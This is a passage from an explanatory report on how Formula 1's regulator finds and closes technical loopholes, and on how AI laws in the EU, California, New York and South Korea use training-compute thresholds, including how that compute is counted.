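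If the report is right, the hot test may have missed the expansion it was meant to catch, because a part that grows when heated shrinks again as it cools. But the published rule requires a measurement with the engine at 130°C and mentions no tolerance. Inspectors may instead have measured cooler parts and calculated the hot ratio from them, which the FIA's February description of its method does not rule out. The FIA has not confirmed the cooling delay, and the report is too indirect to treat as established. The tolerance has slightly better support because *F1 compression ratio saga* reported the same figure in March, though it also said that nobody had announced the figure officially.

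According to Gazzetta.gr, the published rules for 2027 provide for tests at 130°C, with special procedures for extra cavities connected to the combustion chamber, which would address the suspected second chamber. Coch points to a new gap, because an engine could exceed 16:1 when cold. That seems less serious, since cars race with hot engines. A more important difference may remain between the test and a race, because the 130°C figure refers to the oil, according to *F1 compression ratio saga*, and the top of a piston gets much hotter while the engine is running.

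In early November several outlets reported that the FIA and the manufacturers had also agreed to put a sensor in the engine from 2027 to monitor compression live. Gazzetta.gr, citing the Italian site Motorsport.it, stressed that nobody had officially announced the agreement. A sensor would remove the need to recreate racing conditions in a garage. It would presumably record pressure, and the FIA would need a way to infer the geometric ratio from that, because the sensor could not measure a ratio of volumes directly.

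### Brabham's suspension of 1981

Speed, like temperature in the compression dispute, can make a car behave differently on track than at inspection. For 1981 the sport's authorities wanted to reduce the suction under the cars, which grows stronger as the floor gets closer to the road. They banned the sliding skirts that had sealed the sides of the floor and required 6 cm of ground clearance. Inspectors could check the clearance only when a car was standing still.

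Gordon Murray, who had designed the fan car, gave the Brabham BT49C a suspension that used compressed gas and fluid. As the car gained speed, the air pressed it down and squeezed fluid out of the suspension struts. The fluid could return only slowly through a narrow passage, so the car stayed low through slower corners. When the driver slowed down at the end of the race, the car gradually rose to its legal height. The rules forbade drivers to adjust the height, but the Brabham's height changed without any action by the driver.

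Nelson Piquet took pole position, the first place on the starting grid, and won easily in Argentina that April. Rivals complained that the car was plainly less than 6 cm off the ground on the track. Murray answered that every car with springs dips below its resting height under braking or over bumps, so a literal reading of the rule would make the whole field illegal. The officials allowed the system. Other teams soon copied the effect. Some used a switch that let the driver lower the car, which was harder to reconcile with the ban on adjustment.

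### Water-cooled brakes in 1982

A year later, the loophole was in the timing of the weight check. Cars had to weigh at least 580 kg. Several teams using the Cosworth engine could build lighter cars, and wanted to because the turbocharged Renaults and Ferraris had more power. Officials had long let teams top up fluids such as oil and coolant after a race, before weighing the cars.

Brabham, Williams and others fitted large water tanks, which they said were for cooling the brakes. The car released the water early in the race and ran underweight for the remaining laps. Mechanics then refilled the tank before the weighing, which added back tens of kilograms. The water may have cooled the brakes a little, but its main use was to make the car heavy enough to pass the weight check.

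Piquet's Brabham and Keke Rosberg's Williams finished first and second in Brazil in March 1982. Renault and Ferrari protested, and in April an appeal tribunal disqualified both cars, which gave the win to Renault's Alain Prost. Most of the British teams then boycotted the next race, at Imola. Murray's suspension had remained in use because officials had no practical way to measure ride height at speed. The water tanks were easier to ban because a tribunal could stop the refilling without any new instrument.

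### Flexible wings

Aerodynamic parts must stay immobile under a later version of the rule used to ban Renault's mass damper. No material is perfectly rigid, so the FIA applies specified loads to the wings and limits how far they may bend. On the track, the force of the air is spread over the whole wing and can exceed the test load. Engineers can arrange the layers of carbon fibre so that a wing is stiff under the test load but more flexible under racing loads.

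A rear wing that tilts or opens at high speed produces less drag on the straights. A front wing that bends at high speed can give the car good grip in slow corners without making the front too responsive in fast ones. In September 2024, onboard footage from Azerbaijan showed the upper part of McLaren's rear wing lifting slightly on the straight and widening the slot between the wing's two elements. The wing had passed the FIA's tests, but McLaren agreed to modify it after discussions with the FIA.

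The FIA tightened its tests twice in 2025, first for rear wings and then for front wings:

| Part and load | Earlier limit | New limit | First race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear wing slot, 75 kg at either end of the main element | 2 mm change | 0.5 mm change | China, March |
| Front wing, 100 kg on each side | 15 mm | 10 mm | Spain, June |
| Front wing, 100 kg on one side only | 20 mm | 15 mm | Spain, June |
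| Rear edge of the front wing flap, 6 kg at one point | 5 mm | 3 mm | Spain, June |

For the Chinese race alone, the FIA added 0.25 mm to the rear wing limit because teams had so little notice.

Many people expected the front wing test to hurt McLaren, which had won six of the first eight races that season. Its drivers finished first and second in Spain, the first race with the new limits. Either McLaren had gained little from a flexible front wing or it had adapted well to a stiffer one, and one race is not enough to tell which. The FIA revised its flexibility tests again in the regulations for 2027.

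## How do racing regulators close a loophole, and how long does it take?

The FIA has closed some loopholes within days and left others open for years. Much depends on whose agreement it needs.

### From acceptance to punishment

The mildest response is to accept the design. The FIA can do this alone, but if a rival protests, the decision passes to the stewards and the appeal court. If the design is allowed, other teams copy it, as they did with the double diffuser, and the rule stops serving its purpose until somebody rewrites it.

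A technical directive is the FIA's quickest way to object to a design because it needs no vote. Under *Section A* (2026), the general part of the FIA's rulebook, a directive cannot apply retroactively. Directives are also not among the few kinds of FIA document that bind teams in their own right, such as orders for urgent safety measures. A team that thinks a directive misreads the rules can therefore race anyway and argue its case before the stewards, so the FIA risks losing the argument in public.

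The wording of a rule determines who must agree to a new test. The bodywork rules have long let the FIA add load tests for any part it suspects of moving, so it could tighten the wing tests twice in 2025. The engine regulations specified the compression test, so changing it took a vote of the manufacturers. The FIA also has to develop a reliable procedure for a new test, and teams that never used the loophole may have to rebuild parts to pass.

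To ban a design from the next season, the FIA has to take an amendment through the Formula 1 Commission and the World Motor Sport Council. The FIA's *Formula 1 Commission Meeting 14.11.2025* (2025) records that the Commission met four times that year, and that the changes it discussed on 14 November were due before the Council on 10 December. The FIA amends its rules often. It had reached issue 18 of its 2026 technical regulations by 7 May and published issue 19 seven weeks later. Waiting for a new season lets the team keep its advantage until then, while rivals spend money copying a design that will soon be illegal.

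Banning a design mid-season is harder because the teams have already built their cars and because the FIA can be accused of deciding the championship. Unless the reason is safety, the FIA usually looks for broad agreement. In April 2026 the FIA (2026) agreed a package of changes with the team principals, the heads of the engine manufacturers and Formula One Management, using data from the season's first three events. Such changes once required every team's consent. GPFans' *FIA wrestle back power from teams* reports that the World Council later allowed swift changes by majority in exceptional circumstances, so that Ferrari and the two teams it supplied with engines could not jointly block them.

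The strongest response is to penalise the team. This requires no vote, but the FIA must prove the breach to the judges' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The FIA has five years to bring a case, or longer if the team concealed the facts. If the prosecution fails, the team has a ruling in favour of its design.

### Response times in nine cases

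The table covers eight designs from the two previous sections, plus the exhaust-blown diffusers described below. Each raced in Formula 1 and has reasonably firm dates for its first known use and for the response. The response time runs from the first race or the first public evidence to the date the new rule, test or ruling took effect. For rules that changed between seasons, that date is 1 January.

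| Design | First known use | Response took effect | Response time (days) | Instrument | Did results stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brabham fan car | 17 June 1978 | 23 June 1978 | 6 | Immediate ban on safety grounds | Yes |
| Water-cooled brakes | 21 March 1982 | April 1982, before the race on the 25th | under 35 | Disqualification on appeal | No |
| Mercedes compression ratio (alleged) | 8 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 85 | New test and new wording | Yes |
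| Mercedes push-pull steering | 5 July 2020 | 1 January 2021 | 180 | Ban from next season | Yes |
| McLaren rear wing | 15 September 2024 | 23 March 2025 | 189 | Stricter test | Yes |
| Off-throttle exhaust blowing | by 12 May 2011 | 1 January 2012 | at least 234 | Ban from next season, after a failed directive | Yes |
| McLaren F-duct | 14 March 2010 | 1 January 2011 | 293 | Ban from next season | Yes |
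| Renault mass damper | September 2005 | 22 August 2006 | about 340 | FIA's interpretation, upheld on appeal | Yes |
| Double diffuser | 29 March 2009 | 1 January 2011 | 643 | Ban after two seasons | Yes |

The median time to close a loophole is 189 days, about two-thirds of a racing season. Only the water tanks led to anyone losing a result. Even Renault kept the points it had scored with a damper that the court later found illegal. A team can therefore benefit from a loophole even when it expects regulators to close it.

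Some of these figures reflect the racing calendar as much as the FIA's speed. Mercedes showed its steering system at a public test in February 2020, but the pandemic delayed the first race until July. Counting from the test instead of the first race would raise the response time from 180 days to more than 300. McLaren agreed to modify its rear wing well before the stricter wing test took effect.

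I left out the Toyota restrictor because it was cheating, and the Lotus 88 because it never started a Grand Prix.

 The Le Mans and GT cases have no clear closing date, and neither does Brabham's 1981 suspension.

The table can't show how quickly the FIA deals with a typical loophole, or what share of loopholes it finds, because it includes only well-known cases. It leaves out loopholes that nobody noticed, and it may understate the response time for known ones, since a team can use a design for months before outsiders find out. It can also make the FIA look slower than it is, because it misses designs that the FIA rejected in a confidential letter before the car ever raced.

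### The exhaust restriction that lasted one race

By 2011 teams were directing fast-moving exhaust gas at the diffuser to add downforce. This extra downforce faded when the driver lifted off the throttle, just as the car needed grip for a corner, so engineers programmed the engine to keep its throttles open when the driver's foot was off the pedal. In "cold blowing" the engine only pumped air through the exhaust, while in "hot blowing" it also burned fuel.

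The FIA gave its side in Autosport's *Q & A*, which the FIA conducted and supplied itself. Officials had assumed that any aerodynamic benefit was incidental to producing torque, the engine's turning force, until they saw settings that seemed to exist mainly for the aerodynamics. The FIA was now using against the teams the same primary-purpose argument that Brabham had once used to defend its fan, and this required officials to judge the purpose of software.

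On 12 May the FIA told the teams that it would apply the same limits to every car. It soon postponed the limits because it could not find any that stopped the extreme settings without also stopping legitimate ones. The FIA had less trouble with a narrower rule that, from the European Grand Prix at Valencia in June, barred teams from changing engine settings between qualifying and the race. This ruled out settings that an engine could not survive for a full race.

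The main restriction came into force at the British Grand Prix at Silverstone in July, but broke down that weekend in a dispute over exemptions. The FIA let Mercedes keep fuelling four of its eight cylinders under braking, on reliability grounds. Autosport's *FIA confirms off-throttle diffusers will be allowed all season* describes how this infuriated Red Bull, which led the championship with Renault engines. Renault then got its own concession, but by Saturday morning the FIA had decided that it had gone too far. According to Pitpass, it issued a directive limiting Renault to 10 per cent throttle under braking, calling this a "view which we will enforce with immediate effect".

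After two meetings at Silverstone, the teams unanimously agreed to return to the Valencia rules and not to protest against each other over the issue for the rest of the season. The FIA confirmed the reversal on 14 July (*FIA confirms Valencia rules for rest of season*, 2011), so the restriction had applied to only one race. Motor Sport Magazine's *Diffuser row finally defused* judged the restriction impossible to police. The magazine also attributes it to threats of protests from some teams, but the FIA maintains that it acted on its own initiative.

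Teams solved the problem for 2012 by agreeing to strict limits on where the exhaust pipes could end, well above the diffuser. Engine settings stayed unrestricted. Inspectors can measure a pipe's position, whereas at Silverstone officials had been weighing manufacturers' claims about what their engines needed to avoid failure. The manufacturers knew far more about this than the FIA did.

### The Ferrari settlement

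Ferrari's cars were unusually fast on the straights in the autumn of 2019, and rivals suspected that their engines were burning more fuel than the permitted 100 kg an hour. An FIA sensor measured the fuel flow, but it took readings at intervals, so in theory the flow could exceed the limit between readings. Red Bull wrote to the FIA, described possible ways round the sensor and asked whether they were legal. The FIA told all the teams in a technical directive that these methods were illegal.

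On 28 February 2020 the FIA announced that it had finished investigating Ferrari's engine and had reached a settlement whose details would remain confidential. The seven teams that did not use Ferrari engines objected publicly. On 5 March the FIA answered that it had suspected the engine did not always run within the rules, which Ferrari denied. It said it had settled because it doubted that it could produce "unequivocal evidence" of a breach.

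Ferrari kept its 2019 results. In 2020 it won no races and fell from second to sixth in the championship. This is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't prove it, since a car can be slow for many reasons.

The settlement spared the FIA a case that it might have lost. But outsiders never learned whether Ferrari had found a loophole, cheated or done nothing wrong, and the other teams got no precedent. Under the current rules, a team still cannot appeal against the decision to settle. The FIA may publish a summary of the breach and the sanctions, but it does not have to.

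### The spending cap

Since 2021 Formula 1 has also limited how much each team may spend in a year. Red Bull exceeded the limit in the first season by about 1.6 per cent. According to Secjure, the FIA classed this as a minor overspend and settled it through an agreement in which Red Bull accepted a fine and a cut in its development testing. The fine was $7 million. The agreement came in October 2022, more than ten months after Red Bull's Max Verstappen won the 2021 drivers' title. Verstappen kept the title. Aston Martin and Williams paid smaller fines for procedural breaches.

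Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams' minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* reported on 25 November 2026 that the FIA still took eight months to review 2025 spending. Williams had exceeded the cost cap by £627,000, or 0.48 per cent. It accepted a fine and a 1.5 per cent cut in wind tunnel work and airflow simulation over the next 12 months. The team had believed the cost of changing its company structure fell outside the cap, and the FIA found no evidence that it had sought an advantage.

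Work that never appears in a team's Formula 1 accounts is a harder problem. Several teams have sister divisions that apply their engineering to other projects, such as yachts and bicycles. Noble (2026), in *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation*, describes a long-standing suspicion that staff in these divisions, whose pay did not count towards the cost cap, were passing ideas to the racing team.

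The FIA has tried several times to close this gap. In 2023, directive TD45 made teams account in full for any intellectual property that a sister division passed to them. Later, the FIA made teams count the full salary of anyone who contributed to the Formula 1 team at all, instead of only part of it if the person split their time. Neither measure dealt with useful suggestions that a car designer gets from a colleague at the next desk.

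For 2027 the FIA has therefore decided to keep the two groups apart. Coop (2026), in *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole*, gives the title of the new article as *Physical and IT Segregation Between F1 Activities and Non-F1 Activities*. According to Noble, it runs to 12 pages and includes these requirements:

- Formula 1 staff and other staff must have separate offices behind electronic locks, and the team must keep the access logs for three years.
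- Both groups may use a wind tunnel or simulator, but not at the same time.
- They may share a canteen, but nobody may do their main work there.
- Technical information may pass from the Formula 1 team to the other division in limited circumstances, but never the other way.
- Anyone moving to the Formula 1 team must first spend three months working for neither side.

The FIA can enforce all this with on-site inspections and forensic audits of computer systems. It can check door logs, although it can't measure how much an idea from the yacht department is worth. This puts a heavy burden on every team, including those that never broke the cap, and several of them resisted. Noble notes that nobody ever proved the suspicions. At least three years will have passed between TD45 and the new article, longer than any response time in the table.

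### Detection by rivals

Rival teams find many of the loopholes because their engineers know what a legal car should be able to do and because they lose money when another team beats them. They study photographs and onboard footage and hire each other's staff, which is partly how the compression rumour reportedly began.

The spending cap has given teams another reason to complain. A rich team that had missed a loophole could once pay to copy it. Under the cap, money spent on copying is no longer available for developing the rest of the car. Autosport's *Why under the F1 cost cap regulatory mistakes carry compound interest* suggests that Red Bull joined the complaints about Mercedes' engine for this reason, after attempts to match the supposed advantage had perhaps achieved little. This is an interpretation of Red Bull's motives.

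To file a formal complaint with the FIA, a team must name the rule, supply evidence and pay a €10,000 fee plus a €40,000 deposit. It loses the deposit only if the FIA investigates and then brings no charge. Autosport cites an estimate that each place in the constructors' championship is worth around $10 million, so the cost of complaining is small by comparison. The FIA also runs a confidential hotline and can grant immunity to people who reveal a breach, so it can obtain evidence that rivals can't see from outside.

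Relying on rivals to expose a loophole works badly when they all benefit from it. In 2011 the teams even promised not to protest about exhaust blowing.

### Asking the FIA in advance

A team that asks the FIA whether its own design is legal must disclose the drawings, the expected gain, and the likely effects on other rules and on the championship. The FIA can demand further designs and calculations before it answers.

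A team that asks the FIA about a design gets written reasons but no binding ruling. The FIA must remove confidential information before circulating its answer, but rivals can still infer from an anonymous answer that another team has found something worth asking about. A team with a valuable idea may therefore prefer to build it and defend it later, particularly since it would probably keep its results even if that defence failed.

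A team can also use this procedure against a competitor, by describing a trick it suspects the competitor of using and asking whether it may do the same. Red Bull's questions about the fuel sensor revealed little about its own engine, and the FIA sent its answer to every team, including Ferrari.

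## Which AI rules depend on a number, and what does the number trigger?

Laws in force in the EU, California and South Korea attach duties to training compute, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of the four uses a parameter count or a benchmark score alone as a trigger.

| Rule | Training compute | Second condition | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
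| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | over 10^23 FLOP (a guide only) | Can generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documents, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | over 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | None | All of the above, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Same |
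| California SB 53, all frontier developers | over 10^26 operations | None | Transparency reports and incident reports | Main civil penalty does not apply |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million | All of the above, plus a public safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
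| South Korea's AI Basic Act | at least 10^26 FLOP | Advanced technology and a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, report to the government | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### The two EU thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks, which gives a company nothing to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, added a figure of 10^23 training operations in its guidelines. The Commission explains in its published answers to common questions that this is roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above that figure can still fall outside the category if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model below it can fall inside, so a developer gains little legal certainty by stopping at 9 × 10^22.

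The 10^25 threshold is in the law itself. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must then test the model by attacking it as a hostile user might, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft. Developers who release a model as open source are normally exempt from some of the paperwork, but not if the model is in the systemic-risk class.

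A company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's model. As a guide, the Commission treats the company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. The experts who drafted its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be in this class, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. By April 2026, tens of models were on course to pass 10^25 within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

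These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict their sale. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The rule that sets that last date has a gap in its wording. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. It accepts that a version released today may therefore qualify for the 2027 date, if the same run produced a model that was on sale before August 2025. A company could delay its duties by continuing to improve an old model instead of training a new one. The delay would be temporary, and most frontier companies probably want a new pre-training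 run anyway.

### From presumption to designation

A provider is expected to estimate its compute before it starts a large pre-training run. *Article 52*, also in the European Commission's text, requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. A company that has planned its run properly will know before it passes the threshold, so the Commission may hear about a model well before the model exists.

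The provider can contest the classification by sending arguments with its notification. It has to show that, "exceptionally", the model does not present systemic risks despite its training compute, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. Safeguards are generally not enough, since the Commission regards them as managing a risk that still exists. The heavier duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end from then on.

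The system depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders that asks for the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their compute use. The Commission does have some other sources of information, including a secure channel for whistleblowers, and if it learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported to it, it can classify the model itself.

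It can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The test is whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the annex. The criteria are:

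- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including autonomy and the tools the model can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
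- the number of registered end-users

There is no formula for combining these. A provider whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

The European Commission can move a single model into the more heavily regulated class without changing the compute threshold. The FIA has no equivalent power over a car that satisfies its technical regulations.

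The Commission does not seem to have used this power yet. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its announcement of 31 July, names no designated model, and no later Commission document appears to name one. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would settle the question, but it does not seem to have done so. A model above 10^25 enters the systemic-risk class without designation, so the class may have members even if the Commission has designated none.

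The number matters more in practice than the law's wording suggests. Under Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class however little compute was used to train it, and exceeding 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has those capabilities. But the Commission has told providers below 10^25 that it does not expect them to notify it or follow the safety and security duties unless it designates their model. A developer at 9 × 10^24 can therefore wait for a designation before doing either, even if its model is as capable as one above the threshold.

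### California, New York and South Korea

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

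A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must then also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send summaries of its risk assessments to the state. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that the $1 million penalty applies only to these large developers. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly.

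Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a company to avoid the revenue condition by moving its model into a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor proxy for danger. A start-up with billions in investment and no product to sell could train one of the largest models in the world and still face only the lighter duties.

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was harder to get round. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, it covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model, if the computing cost more than $5 million, so it would have included some models far below the main threshold.

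Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the definition doesn't mention distillation or cost, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The heavier duties now depend on California's revenue figure. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York will still require incident reports within 72 hours, which is faster than California requires. The act takes effect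 on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. The act leaves the compute figure to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 and requires a model to also meet all the technology and risk conditions shown in the table. If a company neglects its safety duties, the government must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only for ignoring that order. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

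In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

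### What a developer saves by staying below

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model with 10^25 operations in the tens of millions of euros. A simple calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. Reaching 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million.

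The cost of compliance is much harder to estimate. The table uses a cost of $300,000 a year for each specialist, including overheads. The staffing figures are guesses for a company starting with no safety staff, and they leave out the cost of security equipment and of any delay to the model's release.

| Threshold | Computing cost at the threshold | Extra specialists | Yearly saving from staying below |
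|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 | $140,000 | 0.5–2 | $0.15–0.6 million |
| EU, 10^25 | $14 million | 10–30 | $3–9 million |
| California or New York, 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | $140 million | 1–2 | $0.3–0.6 million |
| California or New York, 10^26, revenue over $500 million | $140 million | 5–15 | $1.5–4.5 million |

Compliance is most expensive relative to computing at the 10^23 threshold, where a year of it could cost more than the training run. But that threshold is only a guide, so a developer can't reliably avoid the duties by staying under it. The incentive to stay under a threshold is probably strongest at 10^25, where the saving is large and the Commission has so far left models below the threshold alone.

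A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could stop just short of 10^25. It would give up a sixth of its compute but save nearly $3 million in computing costs and perhaps $3–9 million a year in compliance costs. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, the company could make up the loss by waiting about two and a half months.

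By contrast, a training run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion, and even the highest compliance figure in the table is less than 1 per cent of that. To get under the EU threshold, the company would have to cut its compute a hundredfold, which at the same rate would put it about five years behind.

The saving is also smaller for a company that already has the staff. A developer with one systemic-risk model can reuse much of its testing and security work for the next. In California and New York, the main duties apply to the developer, not to each model, so a company that has already trained one frontier model gains little by keeping its next one below 10^26. The largest companies are therefore more likely to be tempted to stay under a threshold to avoid outside scrutiny than to save on staff.

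The possible fines add to the incentive in Europe but hardly matter elsewhere. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. South Korea's maximum fine is less than the monthly cost of one of the specialists in the table.

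## How are training compute and parameters counted, and what does the count leave out?

The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations but gives little detail on how to count them. Under recital 111, part of the Act's introductory text, the total covers activities meant to make a model more capable before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). The detailed counting rules are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

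The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission may revise them at any time, though its web page for them offers only the text of 18 July 2025. There is also no formal technical standard, and the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

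The Commission counts compute differently for its two thresholds. For the 10^23 guide figure, a provider adds up only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For 10^25, it must add up all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Generating synthetic data therefore counts toward the higher threshold but not the lower one.

### The two formulas

A provider can estimate its training compute from the chips it used:

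C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP (C) is the number of chips (N) multiplied by how long they ran in seconds (L), the most operations each chip could theoretically perform per second (H), and utilisation (U), the share of that peak the chips actually achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, puts utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent.

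One of the European Commission's worked examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. Each chip could perform at most 3 × 10^14 operations a second, and the Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation. The total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If utilisation were actually 40 per cent, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the guide figure.

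The other formula uses the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. In another of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

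This formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

They prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because a cloud company could help check it. The design method requires the model's size and the amount of training data, which many developers keep secret. But the hardware method counts all the work the chips did, including work that a provider may leave out of the count. The provider may have to run that work on separate machines to exclude it.

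Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips typically work twice as fast when each number takes up half as many bits, so a developer can finish training sooner by using less precise numbers without changing the compute count.

### The 30 per cent margin

A provider may estimate compute by any method as long as, in its best judgement, the true figure is within 30 per cent of the one it reports. A provider that reports 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.01 × 10^25, and one that reports 9.9 × 10^24 may have used almost 1.29 × 10^25.

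The European Commission has a good reason to allow some tolerance, because providers must make their first estimate before training starts. The two formulas also give different results, by a factor of 1.4 on average in the 23 cases where Erben and colleagues could compare them. A run that comes to 1.2 × 10^25 by one method could be 8.6 × 10^24 by the other. Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both figures and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is 1.01 × 10^25. The Commission instead lets the provider choose.

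The Act's presumption depends on the compute a provider actually used, so the margin doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider that knows it has passed 10^25 cannot honestly report less, and it must document its assumptions and keep monitoring its compute. But in a borderline case, a provider can pick the lower of two defensible estimates. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a doubling every nine months, an extra 30 per cent of compute equals a little over three months of progress.

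### What counts

Compute used to generate private synthetic data counts toward the total, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations behind all 100. Otherwise it could use a lot of compute to generate and filter answers but report only the small amount used to generate the ones it kept.

Generating training data can take a lot of compute. The research group Epoch AI, writing with staff from Google DeepMind, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25 per cent of its pre-training compute budget, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case. The share was even larger for AlphaGo Zero, an older Go-playing program that learned from games against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took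 only 10^11. Counting only the updates to the program's parameters would therefore miss more than 99 per cent of the operations.

A developer can also build a model by averaging the parameters of several existing models, or by starting from parameters that are already trained. The European Commission expects the developer to count the compute that went into those parameters. Merging ten models of 10^24 FLOP each would thus bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, which may overstate what the merged model can do, since merging might add little capability. For some ways of combining models, Erben and colleagues would have counted only the component that took the most compute, but they acknowledged that a developer could use this to hide compute. The Commission's approach prevents a developer from training a large model in pieces and counting only one of them.

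The Commission regards later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, so training done after release still counts and can take the model past 10^25 FLOP.

### What need not count

The Commission lists six kinds of compute that providers may leave out, and it may change the list as the technology develops. Two of them offer little scope for abuse. One is the compute used to recalculate intermediate results, which developers often discard during training to save memory. Repeating these calculations adds nothing to the model, so with them left out, two developers who train the same model on the same data get the same count, however much memory they have.

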